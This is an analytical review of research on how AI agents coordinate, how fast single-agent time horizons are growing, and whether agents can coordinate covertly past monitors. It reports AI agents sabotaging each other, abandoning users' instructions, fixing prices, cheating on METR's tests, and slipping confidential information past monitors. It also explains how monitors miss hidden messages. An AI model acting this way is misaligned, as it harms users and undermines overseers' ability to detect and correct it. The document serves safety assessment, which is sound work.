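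A separate Anthropic test makes it unlikely that Mythos 5 groups do well here simply because their members believe whoever speaks up. An agent had to make decisions based on reports from four scripted sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed at about 85%, while the Sonnet models' fell to 62%.

### Coordination or parallel behaviour?

Agents that run on the same model can look coordinated because they behave alike. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name. An observer might have assumed they had agreed on it.

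*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) proposes a way to tell the difference. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each guess a number, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't talk to each other and don't know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all respond the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to settle into different roles.

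One of Riedl's measures asks whether the group as a whole predicts its own future better than its members do:

S = I(V now; V next) − the sum over all agents k of I(Xₖ now; V next)

V is the group's error, and Xₖ is agent k's guess, measured from an equal share of the target. I(A; B) is the mutual information of A and B, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A positive S means the group's error carries information about the next round beyond what the individual guesses carry separately. If the guesses share a lot of information, the sum counts it several times, so S can be negative even when the agents complement each other.

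Riedl then scrambles the records and recalculates the score. One scramble mixes up which agent made which guess. Another shifts the agents' records in time relative to one another, which keeps each agent's own pattern but destroys any alignment between agents. If the scrambled data score as high as the real data, individual behaviour can account for the result.

In the main experiment, the pooled evidence for coordination across 600 groups was strong. But only about 3.5% of individual groups reached the 5% significance level on this measure, no more than chance would produce. The method can therefore describe a population of groups, but it isn't yet much use for establishing that a particular group is coordinating.

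In some groups, Riedl used the prompt to give the agents personalities and tell them to think about what the others might do. The joint behaviour of three agents helped to predict the group's next error only in these groups. Yet they did not solve the game significantly more often than the others. In the data, groups did better when their members both complemented each other and worked toward the same goal, but neither was enough alone. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers should apply tests like Riedl's before they claim that a group is more than the sum of its parts.

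### Is there a trend to extrapolate?

We can't yet extrapolate how well AI agents will work together. That would require testing several generations of models on the same tasks with the same tools, and repeating the tests enough times to separate progress from noise. None of these studies does this.

The scores from the two programming benchmarks can't be combined to show a trend. Opus 4.8 scored 16% on contradictory pairs, lower than the 25% that older models scored in *CooperBench*, but Mediratta and colleagues deliberately excluded contradictory pairs that a simple merge could solve. Among the nine models Kim and colleagues tested, both teams and single agents did better as the models' general ability rose. Better individual skill could explain both improvements, however, and none of the models is newer than 2025. Destefanis and Aste used only one model, so their results can't show a trend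 across models.

Anthropic's experiments are the most promising, because they gave several of its models the same tests. With 400 votes per model, the margin of error is within about five percentage points, so chance does not explain Mythos 5's lead. But the other models' scores, between 17% and 36%, would not have led a forecaster to expect its 85%, and a single jump does not show when the next will come. The game experiment includes only two pairs of successive models: Sonnet 4.6 and 5, and Opus 4.6 and 4.8.

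Even a good series of past scores could stop predicting later ones if training changes. In August 2025 Epoch AI expected developers to stop hard-coding how agents divide their work and to train models to coordinate instead. If Mythos 5's skill came from such training, other developers could produce a similar jump whenever they choose to invest in it. If the skill emerged as general ability improved, it should appear in other models as they catch up. These explanations imply quite different forecasts, and the published scores don't distinguish between them.

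On balance, Anthropic's newer models seem to work together better than its older ones, at least on Anthropic's own tests. We don't know how fast they are improving, or whether other developers' models are improving too. Rerunning one of the existing benchmarks on every major release, with a single-agent comparison each time, would start to answer both questions. A tester needs about 250 independent tasks per model (somewhat fewer if both models attempt the same ones) to have an 80% chance of telling a model that succeeds 16% of the time from one that succeeds 26% of the time. *CooperBench* has enough tasks, with 652, but the 85 contradictory pairs from Mediratta and colleagues are too few.

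### Could better teamwork make agents safer?

Hammond and colleagues distinguish between miscoordination, conflict and collusion, which suggests that better teamwork could make groups of agents safer in some ways and more dangerous in others. One of Anthropic's experiments provides some evidence for the hopeful side. Researchers told each of three copies of the same model to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and none of the copies knew at first that the others existed. They had four hours, and the researchers ran the test 120 times per model.

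Whichever model they ran on, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent forcibly shutting the others out or never reached a settlement. In this setting, an agent that could work out what the others were trying to do caused less lasting damage.

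The 98% figure covers only the final outcome. In some of the Mythos runs, one agent had won by force before it backed down and negotiated. Anthropic concludes that cooperativeness doesn't simply rise with other abilities, and that more capable models can also resort to force more quickly. The agents in each run were copies of one model, so the result may not carry over to agents from different developers, and many real conflicts would be between such agents.

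A truce between agents also may not be what their users want. Many of the successful runs ended well, with the agents cleaning up after themselves and asking a human to step in. But in several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. One agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others but favour its own side. In a separate market game, Anthropic's agents used similar skills to fix prices.

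So fewer conflicts doesn't necessarily mean less harm. In an invented example, a population of agents causes ten conflicts a month, each doing one unit of damage, and two joint attacks, each doing ten units, for a total of 30 units. If better teamwork prevents eight of the conflicts but triples the number of successful attacks, incidents fall from twelve to eight while damage rises to 62 units. If the attacks were mild enough or the conflicts destructive enough, the same improvement in teamwork would reduce the damage.

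Assessors therefore need to decide which harm they are using a coordination score to anticipate. A high rate of truces is somewhat reassuring about the risk that agents will get in each other's way. A sharp rise in the hidden-profile votes, like the one with Mythos 5, is a reason to retest any harmful task that requires agents to pool what they know.

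## What does the growth in task length say about groups of agents?

There is no trend yet in coordination scores, but there is one in the length of the tasks that a single agent can complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has measured this length for models going back to 2019, and its chart is among the most widely quoted evidence of how fast AI is improving. The chart helps to predict which tasks a group could attempt at all, because growth in task length makes each member more capable. But it isn't enough to forecast how a group's abilities will change, because the same gain in individual skill can greatly change one group and barely affect another, depending on how the agents' work fits together.

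### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and explains its current method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The measurement starts with people. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a computer can score. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable times. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. To the results METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very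 long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs, H is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of H. That roughly fits Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon that Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts at 4 hours. A model with H = 16 hours and b = 1 would succeed 95% of the time on 50-minute tasks and 5% of the time on 300-hour tasks, though METR's tasks aren't nearly that long.

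The 16 hours in a 16-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people in METR's tests have no background on the projects, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours. An experienced employee might need much less time.

A 50% success rate also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of success on every attempt. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the rest.

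### How fast the horizon is growing

In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, from August 2025, one of 3 hours 34 minutes. METR had earlier put GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. The model was the same, but METR had changed the tasks and the testing software, and that alone added almost two-thirds of a doubling. (In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%.)

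Estimates of the doubling time range from three to seven months, largely because they cover different periods. The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In its January update, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024.

METR revised the chart again in November 2026, in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The doubling time on the chart before the revision was four months, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

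To extrapolate, a forecaster assumes that the doubling time D stays constant:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t / D)

If we take H₀ as 16 hours in March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview, the horizon must grow tenfold to reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. That takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings.

| Doubling time | Months from 16 to 160 hours | Date of reaching 160 hours | Predicted horizon in September 2026 |
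|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 | January 2027 | 66 hours |
| 3.6 months | 12 | March 2027 | 51 hours |
| 4 months | 13 | April 2027 | 45 hours |
| 7 months | 23 | February 2028 | 29 hours |

The last column can be roughly checked against Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026. Astra's horizon of a work week, or about 40 hours, is closest to the four-month prediction. But the starting point, Mythos Preview's horizon, is only a lower bound. If its true horizon was 24 hours, reaching 40 hours in six months implies a doubling time of about eight months. Astra's figure also comes from a new set of tasks, and GPT-5's revision shows how much a new set can change a result.

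Some doublings may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks using a flexible curve. Difficulty for AI systems barely rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but outside that range it rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes is near the start of the easier range, so a trend line that begins with similar models may be steep partly because of the tasks used.

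### How the yardstick ran out

Fitting the curve requires both tasks that a model completes and tasks that it fails, and in early 2026 METR began to run short of tasks that models fail. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR's confidence interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", according to the newsletter Understanding AI. In May METR added a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

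Cheating caused a different problem in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR caught the model cheating, by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies, more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
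|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the two figures to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 with boots on. Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, and the resulting interval runs from less than two days of work to more than five years. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

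METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement may well be right, but because it relied partly on the trend, a forecaster can't count it as new evidence that the trend continued.

I don't think either scoring rule is right for a danger threshold. Someone planning a cyberattack doesn't care whether an agent breaks the rules, so counting every cheat as a failure could understate the danger. But a loophole in a test may be far easier to exploit than a defended system, so counting every cheat as a success could overstate the danger. An assessor would do better to publish both figures, and to use the higher one when concluding that agents are below the threshold.

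METR's November update added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, which extends the range of task lengths it can measure. It also tried tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, so the fast growth in task length may not carry over to work such as choosing which goal is worth pursuing. This is only partly reassuring for danger thresholds, because a person can make those choices and leave the rest to the agents.

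### Does the growth carry over to real work?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates agents' success rates on the company's own researchers' tasks, which are messier than METR's. Between March and October, the estimated unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

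Fitting METR's logistic curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. The 80% horizon grows only from about 13 minutes to 16, because success improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. Each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data, so the exact minutes are unreliable.

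Naam reaches a similar conclusion from more of OpenAI's data. After adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, he estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI's data and 9 minutes for comparable data from Google. Projections from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

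Some of this gap comes from the units. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam cites an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained, and a difference in units doesn't explain the slow growth. For groups, the slow growth at 80% is probably the more important finding, because agents that depend on one another need to be reliable.

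### Is AI speeding up its own progress?

The extrapolation also fails if the doubling time changes, and METR found signs of that at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's researchers had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Their report, published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

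The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR's best estimate is that the use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though with a lot of uncertainty. In informal polls, staff reported that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive, but METR treats these polls as very weak evidence.

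Naam mentions a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five-point rise in the Epoch index. If that also holds for Anthropic's version of the index and for the 50% horizon, an index rising 1.9 times as fast would cut a four-month doubling time to about two months. The horizon would then grow from 16 to 160 hours in seven months instead of thirteen.

The November chart is less dramatic, since 3.6 months is only slightly faster than four. One reason may be that METR's estimate for Anthropic includes unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate without the newest internal models was about 1.7. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors.

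Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but argues that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster too. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

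This shortens the lead time of any indicator built on public models, because by the time a released model reaches a warning level, the developer may already be using a stronger one internally. Well-informed people can also misjudge the pace. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

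### Why a group doesn't inherit its members' horizon

Even a perfect forecast for single agents would not answer the question about groups. None of the tasks in METR's original paper involves other agents. METR acknowledges this in a passage that Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*, and expects that coordinating or competing with other agents would make tasks harder.

METR also leaves out the work that suits groups best. It wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because they could be split among a thousand people. That makes sense for measuring how long an agent can keep a difficult project on track. But a search for security flaws can be split up in much the same way, and Anthropic's 45 agents found 266 flaws.

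Suppose 45 agents each try the same task independently, and each succeeds 5% of the time. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.95^45 = 90%

Now suppose that the task has 45 steps, one per agent, and that each agent gets its step right 95% of the time. If a single mistake ruins the whole, the chance of success is:

0.95^45 = 10%

The same agents could be in both groups. With a 16-hour horizon and the curve from earlier (b = 1), an agent succeeds 5% of the time on a task of about 300 hours, which would take a person almost two months, and 95% of the time on a step of about 50 minutes. In theory, the first group nearly always completes the 300-hour task, while the second nearly always fails at a chain of 50-minute steps that adds up to 38 hours.

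The 90% figure holds only under two conditions. First, someone has to be able to recognise a correct answer, because picking one of the 45 attempts at random brings the success rate back to 5%. This is easy if the task is to break into a computer, since the attacker can see whether it worked, and hard if the task is to design a new chemical. Second, the attempts have to be independent. GPT-5 always failed on some tasks near its horizon, and another 44 copies would presumably have failed on them too. If a model averages 5% because it always succeeds on one task in twenty and always fails on the rest, 45 attempts do no better than one.

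The 10% figure is too low for agents that check each other's work. If they catch every error and can retry the step once, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole project 89% of the time. If they catch only half the errors, the project succeeds 30% of the time. The table shows how these results change as the members' horizon grows.

| Members' 50% horizon | 45 independent tries at a 300-hour task | 45 dependent steps, no checking | 45 dependent steps, every error caught and retried once |
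|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 90% | 10% | 89% |
| 32 hours | 99% | 31% | 97% |
| 64 hours | over 99% | 56% | 99% |

The first doubling of the horizon triples the success rate of the dependent group without checks and hardly affects the other two. Perfect checking helps the dependent group more than two doublings do. So a group could become dangerous because its members get better at catching each other's mistakes, while METR's chart stays on trend. But if the growth in task length comes mostly from agents completing longer tasks half the time, with little gain in reliability on short steps, groups whose agents depend on each other may improve much less than one would expect from the chart.

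The number of attempts also grows independently of the time horizon. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. At the 90th percentile, usage more than doubled in a month, to $23,000 a day. One month of growth at one company doesn't establish a trend, but it does show exposure increasing in a way that a time horizon doesn't measure.

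### What a horizon for groups would have to measure

A group's time horizon could be defined as the length of task that a stated number of agents, with stated tools, channels and compute, completes in half of its attempts. The first difficulty is that "length" could mean total hours of work or elapsed time. If four people working full time finish a project in a week, they do 160 hours of work in 40 working hours. A good test would time teams of people as well as individuals and report both total work and elapsed time, since some attacks depend on speed.

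It would also have to vary how much the agents depend on each other, since that alone accounts for the difference between 90% and 10% in the example. An average over both kinds of task would mostly reflect how many of each the testers included. The 50% horizon also isn't enough, because for 45 unchecked steps to succeed even half the time, each has to succeed 98.5% of the time. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones, but for groups that effort may be worthwhile.

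Measuring what a group of agents adds requires a comparison with a single agent that attempts the same tasks with the same compute. R&D World reports that OpenAI's "ultra mode", in which GPT-5.6 Sol hands out work to other agents, raised the model's score on one benchmark from 88.8 to 91.9. That cut failures by more than a quarter, but some of the gain may come from extra compute.

Running METR's evaluation on groups of agents would be expensive. Evaluating one model takes about a thousand runs and at least one to two weeks, and with 45 agents in each run, that would mean running about 45,000 agents. A less expensive start would be to take a few dozen of METR's longer tasks and give each one to a single agent, to ten agents working separately with a checker, and to ten agents that each have to do a part, with the same total compute for each setup. Repeating this for each major model release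 would show whether the groups' time horizons grow at the same rate as the single agent's. If they do, METR's doubling times could be used for groups too.

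## Can agents coordinate without being noticed, and is that changing?

Tests of task length measure what agents can do openly. Many safeguards for groups of agents rely on a person or another AI model to read the agents' messages to each other and step in if they plan something harmful. If agents can coordinate without the observer noticing, a monitored group could become dangerous sooner than expected from its members' skills.

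Researchers measure covert coordination in three ways. Some tell agents to pass a hidden message and count how often they succeed, which tests capability. Others give agents an opportunity to collude without suggesting it, which tests propensity. A few allow no messages and check whether the agents still make matching choices. These measures are easy to confuse, but a model can score high on one and low on another.

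### What counts as a success

Covert signalling means passing information between agents without an observer noticing. It succeeds only if the partner understands the message, the observer misses it, and the agents still finish their ordinary task, since failing at it could attract attention. If each of these happens 80% of the time, independently, all three happen together only 51% of the time. A study that checks only one of them will overstate the success rate.

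In practice they aren't independent, because a message that is clear to the partner is often clear to the observer too. Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SNEAK*, measure this with a word game. A model sees about a dozen words from one category, learns which of them is secret, and writes a message of up to five words. An ally who knows the secret has to pick that message out from decoys, and an observer who doesn't know it has to guess the word. The score for each message is:

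score = U × (1 − L)

U measures how well the ally recognises the message, and L measures how much the message reveals to the observer. Both are scaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect performance gives 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 63% on U and 50% on L, which would give a score of 32% if the two were unrelated. Its actual score was 21%, because its most recognisable messages also tended to reveal the most.

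Avsian and Heck also counted how often the ally chose correctly while the observer chose wrongly. People managed this 55% of the time and the nine models between 10% and 34%. Sending a synonym for the category worked 30% of the time, better than eight of the nine models. Google's fairly small Gemma-3-27B was the best model, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored about 21%, so greater general ability didn't make models better at this game. A different prompting method raised Gemma's result from 34% to 41%, which suggests the scores depend partly on the testers' effort.

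### When agents are told to hide something

Research on covert signalling between language models largely starts with *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tested six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In about 26% of attempts, pairs of GPT-4 agents coordinated through a hidden message without the overseer noticing. The researchers concluded that monitoring and standard security would probably contain the risk from models of that time, but warned that the skills were improving quickly.

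They also pointed out that hidden messages can, under some conditions, be statistically indistinguishable from innocent ones. In that case, even a very capable observer could not detect them just by reading the messages. GPT-4 was poor at the skills this requires. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *Despite Instructions* that Zolkowski and colleagues have since shown that models can hide information in ordinary text on request, without being given a code.

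In most of this work, the agents already know who their partner is. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find a partner. The researchers put three, five or seven agents in a simulated company's public chat to work on a payment system. Two of the agents had secret instructions to identify a partner, but neither knew who it was or whether one existed. A trial succeeded if each named the other within 15 rounds. In half of the conditions, the researchers also gave these two agents general guidance on how to signal. Each percentage in the table comes from 30 trials.

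| Model | Without guidance (3, 5, 7 agents) | With guidance (3, 5, 7 agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70%, 43%, 37% | 93%, 57%, 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 90%, 83%, 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 43%, 13%, 3% |
| Random guessing | 25%, 6%, 3% | 25%, 6%, 3% |

An assessor who ran only the version without guidance would have concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.6 can't do this. Judging by its private notes, it often held back because it might get caught. GPT-5.1 mostly waited for the other agent to make the first move. Gemini needed no guidance, but its agents still had instructions to find a partner, so even the 70% doesn't measure how often agents would look for one on their own.

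### What agents do without being asked

The broadest study of agents' propensity to collude is *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), first released in February 2026, which audited 19 models. Teams of agents divided up work, such as a list of software tasks, with the goal of benefiting the whole team. The researchers then gave two randomly chosen members a private channel, without hinting that they should collude. An AI judge scored the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5, and the researchers calculated whether the pair's choices favoured the pair over its teammates.

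The private channel raised the average judge score by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71) but had no detectable effect on the agents' actions. The pair gained an advantage in 11 of the 19 models. This is weak support for the abstract's claim that most models show a propensity to collude, because 19 tosses of a fair coin would give at least 11 heads about a third of the time. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own reward, it gained an advantage in 15 of the 19.

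One model, GPT-4.1 mini, did show a significant change in actions when the researchers ran it 50 times instead of 10. But they picked it for the rerun because its first result was high, and they call the finding exploratory. They also can't separate the effect of privacy from that of having an extra place to talk. Because they could read the private channel, the audit doesn't test whether agents can hide anything.

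Dineen and colleagues tested agents that had a reason to break a rule. One agent had to keep a finding confidential, but the pair scored only if its partner acted on that finding, and a monitor screened every message. The partner chose among four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. After 60 rounds, it chose correctly 99% of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol as the sender, 96% with GPT-5.6 Terra, 37% with Claude Opus 5, 22% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 4% with Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 scored below chance because the monitor rejected nearly all its messages, and a rejected message counted as a failure.

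These percentages reflect both capability and propensity. Sol can evidently get the information across, and will do so against an explicit instruction if the scoring rewards it. A low score could mean that a model can't get the information across or that it mostly obeys the instruction.

### Coordination without any messages

Agents may need little communication to coordinate, as Anthropic's pricing game shows. Three to eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price and resold it, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In round 1, an agent warned that a price war would destroy everyone's margins and offered to divide the market. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by using the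 public list of offers.

Anthropic calls both outcomes collusion. The agreement on minimum prices clearly is. The matching prices are more ambiguous, because sellers with identical costs also end up at the same price when they compete hard. What matters is how high that price is, and Anthropic doesn't report it, or the number of games it ran. A simple index would be:

C = (P − P_c) / (P_m − P_c)

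P is the actual price, P_c the price under full competition, and P_m the price a single seller with no rivals would charge. In Anthropic's game, the wholesale price was 10. If a lone seller would charge 20 (an invented figure), then C = 0 at a price of 10 and C = 0.5 at a price of 15, although the agents' prices match exactly in both cases.

According to the summary in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues found that agents set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and that small changes in the prompt can change how far above it they go. The agents seem to avoid price cuts partly because they expect rivals to retaliate.

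Collusion between AI agents can be fragile. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), agents kept prices high when they were alike, but less so when they differed. Simply telling them not to collude brought prices down almost to cost, below the level expected under ordinary competition. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that the outcome depends on how sellers deploy their agents and which rivals those agents face, so auditing the model and its prompt isn't enough.

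An indicator that counts suspicious messages can't detect this, because the count is zero whether prices are competitive or collusive. The posted prices do carry information between the sellers, but a market can't work without them, so nobody can treat them as suspicious in themselves. Reading the agents' stated reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine models in markets with two and three sellers. The model whose reasoning best reflected the structure of its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level in both kinds of market. An indicator for this kind of coordination has to measure the outcome, as C does. A tester could also force one seller to cut its price and see whether the others punish it and then return to the high price.

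Two copies of a model can make matching choices without strategy. Motwani and colleagues report that GPT-4 and a copy of itself, asked to choose the same random number without communicating, did so about half the time. If a model picks each number i with probability pᵢ, two independent copies match with probability Σ pᵢ². A model that picks one number 70% of the time will match its copy at least 49% of the time, even if neither takes the other into account. To find out whether the agents are coordinating, a tester would have to compare how often they match when asked to match with how often they match when simply asked for a number.

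The distinction makes no difference to a customer who overpays, but it matters for a forecast because coordination that comes from shared habits should weaken as agents from different developers mix. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) compares more than 20 models with people in games that players win only if their choices match. That comparison could be a starting point for tracking whether coordination weakens.

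### How the observer changes the rate

Kaushik and colleagues had monitors score the same conversations in nine setups, which varied the monitor's model and how much of the conversation it could use. They set each monitor's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the ordinary agents. The monitors caught between 17% and 45% of the Gemini pairs that had found each other without guidance. Those pairs had succeeded in half of the 90 trials, so they succeeded without being caught in 28% to 42% of trials, depending only on the monitor. Detection ranged from 27% to 54% when the monitors had a description of what to look for.

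A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, which matters as much as the choice of monitor. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an operator with 10,000 honest agents would have to deal with 500 false accusations.

Observers can also notice attempted collusion without fully penalising it. In a separate game by the same researchers, AI observers recognised veiled proposals as attempted collusion in 81% to 99% of cases, but often imposed less than the full penalty because the evidence fell short of proof. Some of these cases would be recorded as undetected if researchers counted penalties, but not if they asked the observers what they thought.

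The same problem affects audits of agents' tendency to collude. Nakamura and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a judge, and it agreed with a panel of people about as well as an individual person did. When they used the smaller GPT-5.4 nano instead, the collusion scores fell.

### Can results from different years form a trend?

| Study | What the agents were told | Observer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
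| Motwani and colleagues, 2024 | Pass a hidden message | An overseer model | 26% (GPT-4) |
| Avsian and Heck, March 2026 | Hint at a word without revealing it | Three open-weight models | 10% to 34% |
| Dineen and colleagues, September 2026 | Keep a finding confidential | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4% to 99% |
| Kaushik and colleagues, October 2026 | Find a secret partner | None that affected the rate | 0% to 93% |

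The 26% from 2024 and the 99% from 2026 aren't on the same scale, so the gap between them isn't a measure of progress. In Dineen and colleagues' game, 26% would be no better than guessing. The tasks, observers and number of rounds also differ.

Comparisons within a single study avoid this problem, but their results differ. Motwani and colleagues found that the underlying skills rose with general ability. In Avsian and Heck's game, some of the strongest models did worse than weaker ones. Nakamura and colleagues found that a private channel tended to change the actions of larger models less than those of smaller ones, though this result concerns propensity, not ability. Dineen and colleagues suggest that Sol and Terra may have crossed a capability threshold that Luna has not. They may be right, but they tested no model from 2024, so their results can't show when the ability appeared.

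These results suggest that by September 2026 at least two models could reliably get information past a monitor that ran on a model as strong as their own. Published results from 2024 show nothing comparable. We don't know how fast this ability grew in between or how many other models have it.

A proper series would keep the observer fixed, with the same model, instructions, view of the conversation and false-alarm rate each time. The observer should have open weights, which anyone can download and keep, because a company can change or retire a model that it offers only through its own servers. Avsian and Heck's design comes close, since the same three open-weight models act as ally and observer for every sender, and they rank the senders in nearly the same order.

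The partner also has to stay the same. In another of Dineen and colleagues' tests, Sol read Sonnet 5's messages with a success rate well above chance, but the rate fell to chance when the two swapped roles. A tester could link the series to earlier results by running Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model that Motwani and colleagues tested in 2024. The series would also need harder versions of the tasks, because one model already scores 99%. It would need more than 30 trials per condition to rule out low success rates.

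If the observer changes between measurements, a flat success rate can hide a large improvement in the agents. Suppose that in the first year, partners understand 60% of the messages and the observer catches 30% of those, so 42% succeed. In the second year, partners understand 90% and a newer observer catches 55% of those, so 41% succeed. If the old observer would catch only 15% of the new messages, the success rate against it would have risen from 42% to 77%. An assessor needs both second-year figures, because the 77% shows how much the agents have improved and the 41% is the better guide to the risk in a system that uses the newer observer.

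### Successes that nobody records

In laboratory experiments, researchers assign the agents' roles, so they know which agents colluded even when the monitor doesn't. This mostly removes the common worry that the data from these experiments leave out the most important cases of successful collusion because nobody noticed them.

If monitors in a real deployment catch a share d of the cases of covert coordination, the true number is roughly the number caught divided by d. Kaushik and colleagues' monitors caught 17% to 45%. At those rates, ten confirmed cases would imply between 22 and 59 in total. Finding none would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as 5 cases at the higher rate and 16 at the lower. This upper limit grows without bound as d approaches zero, so clean logs alone can't rule out undetectable messages.

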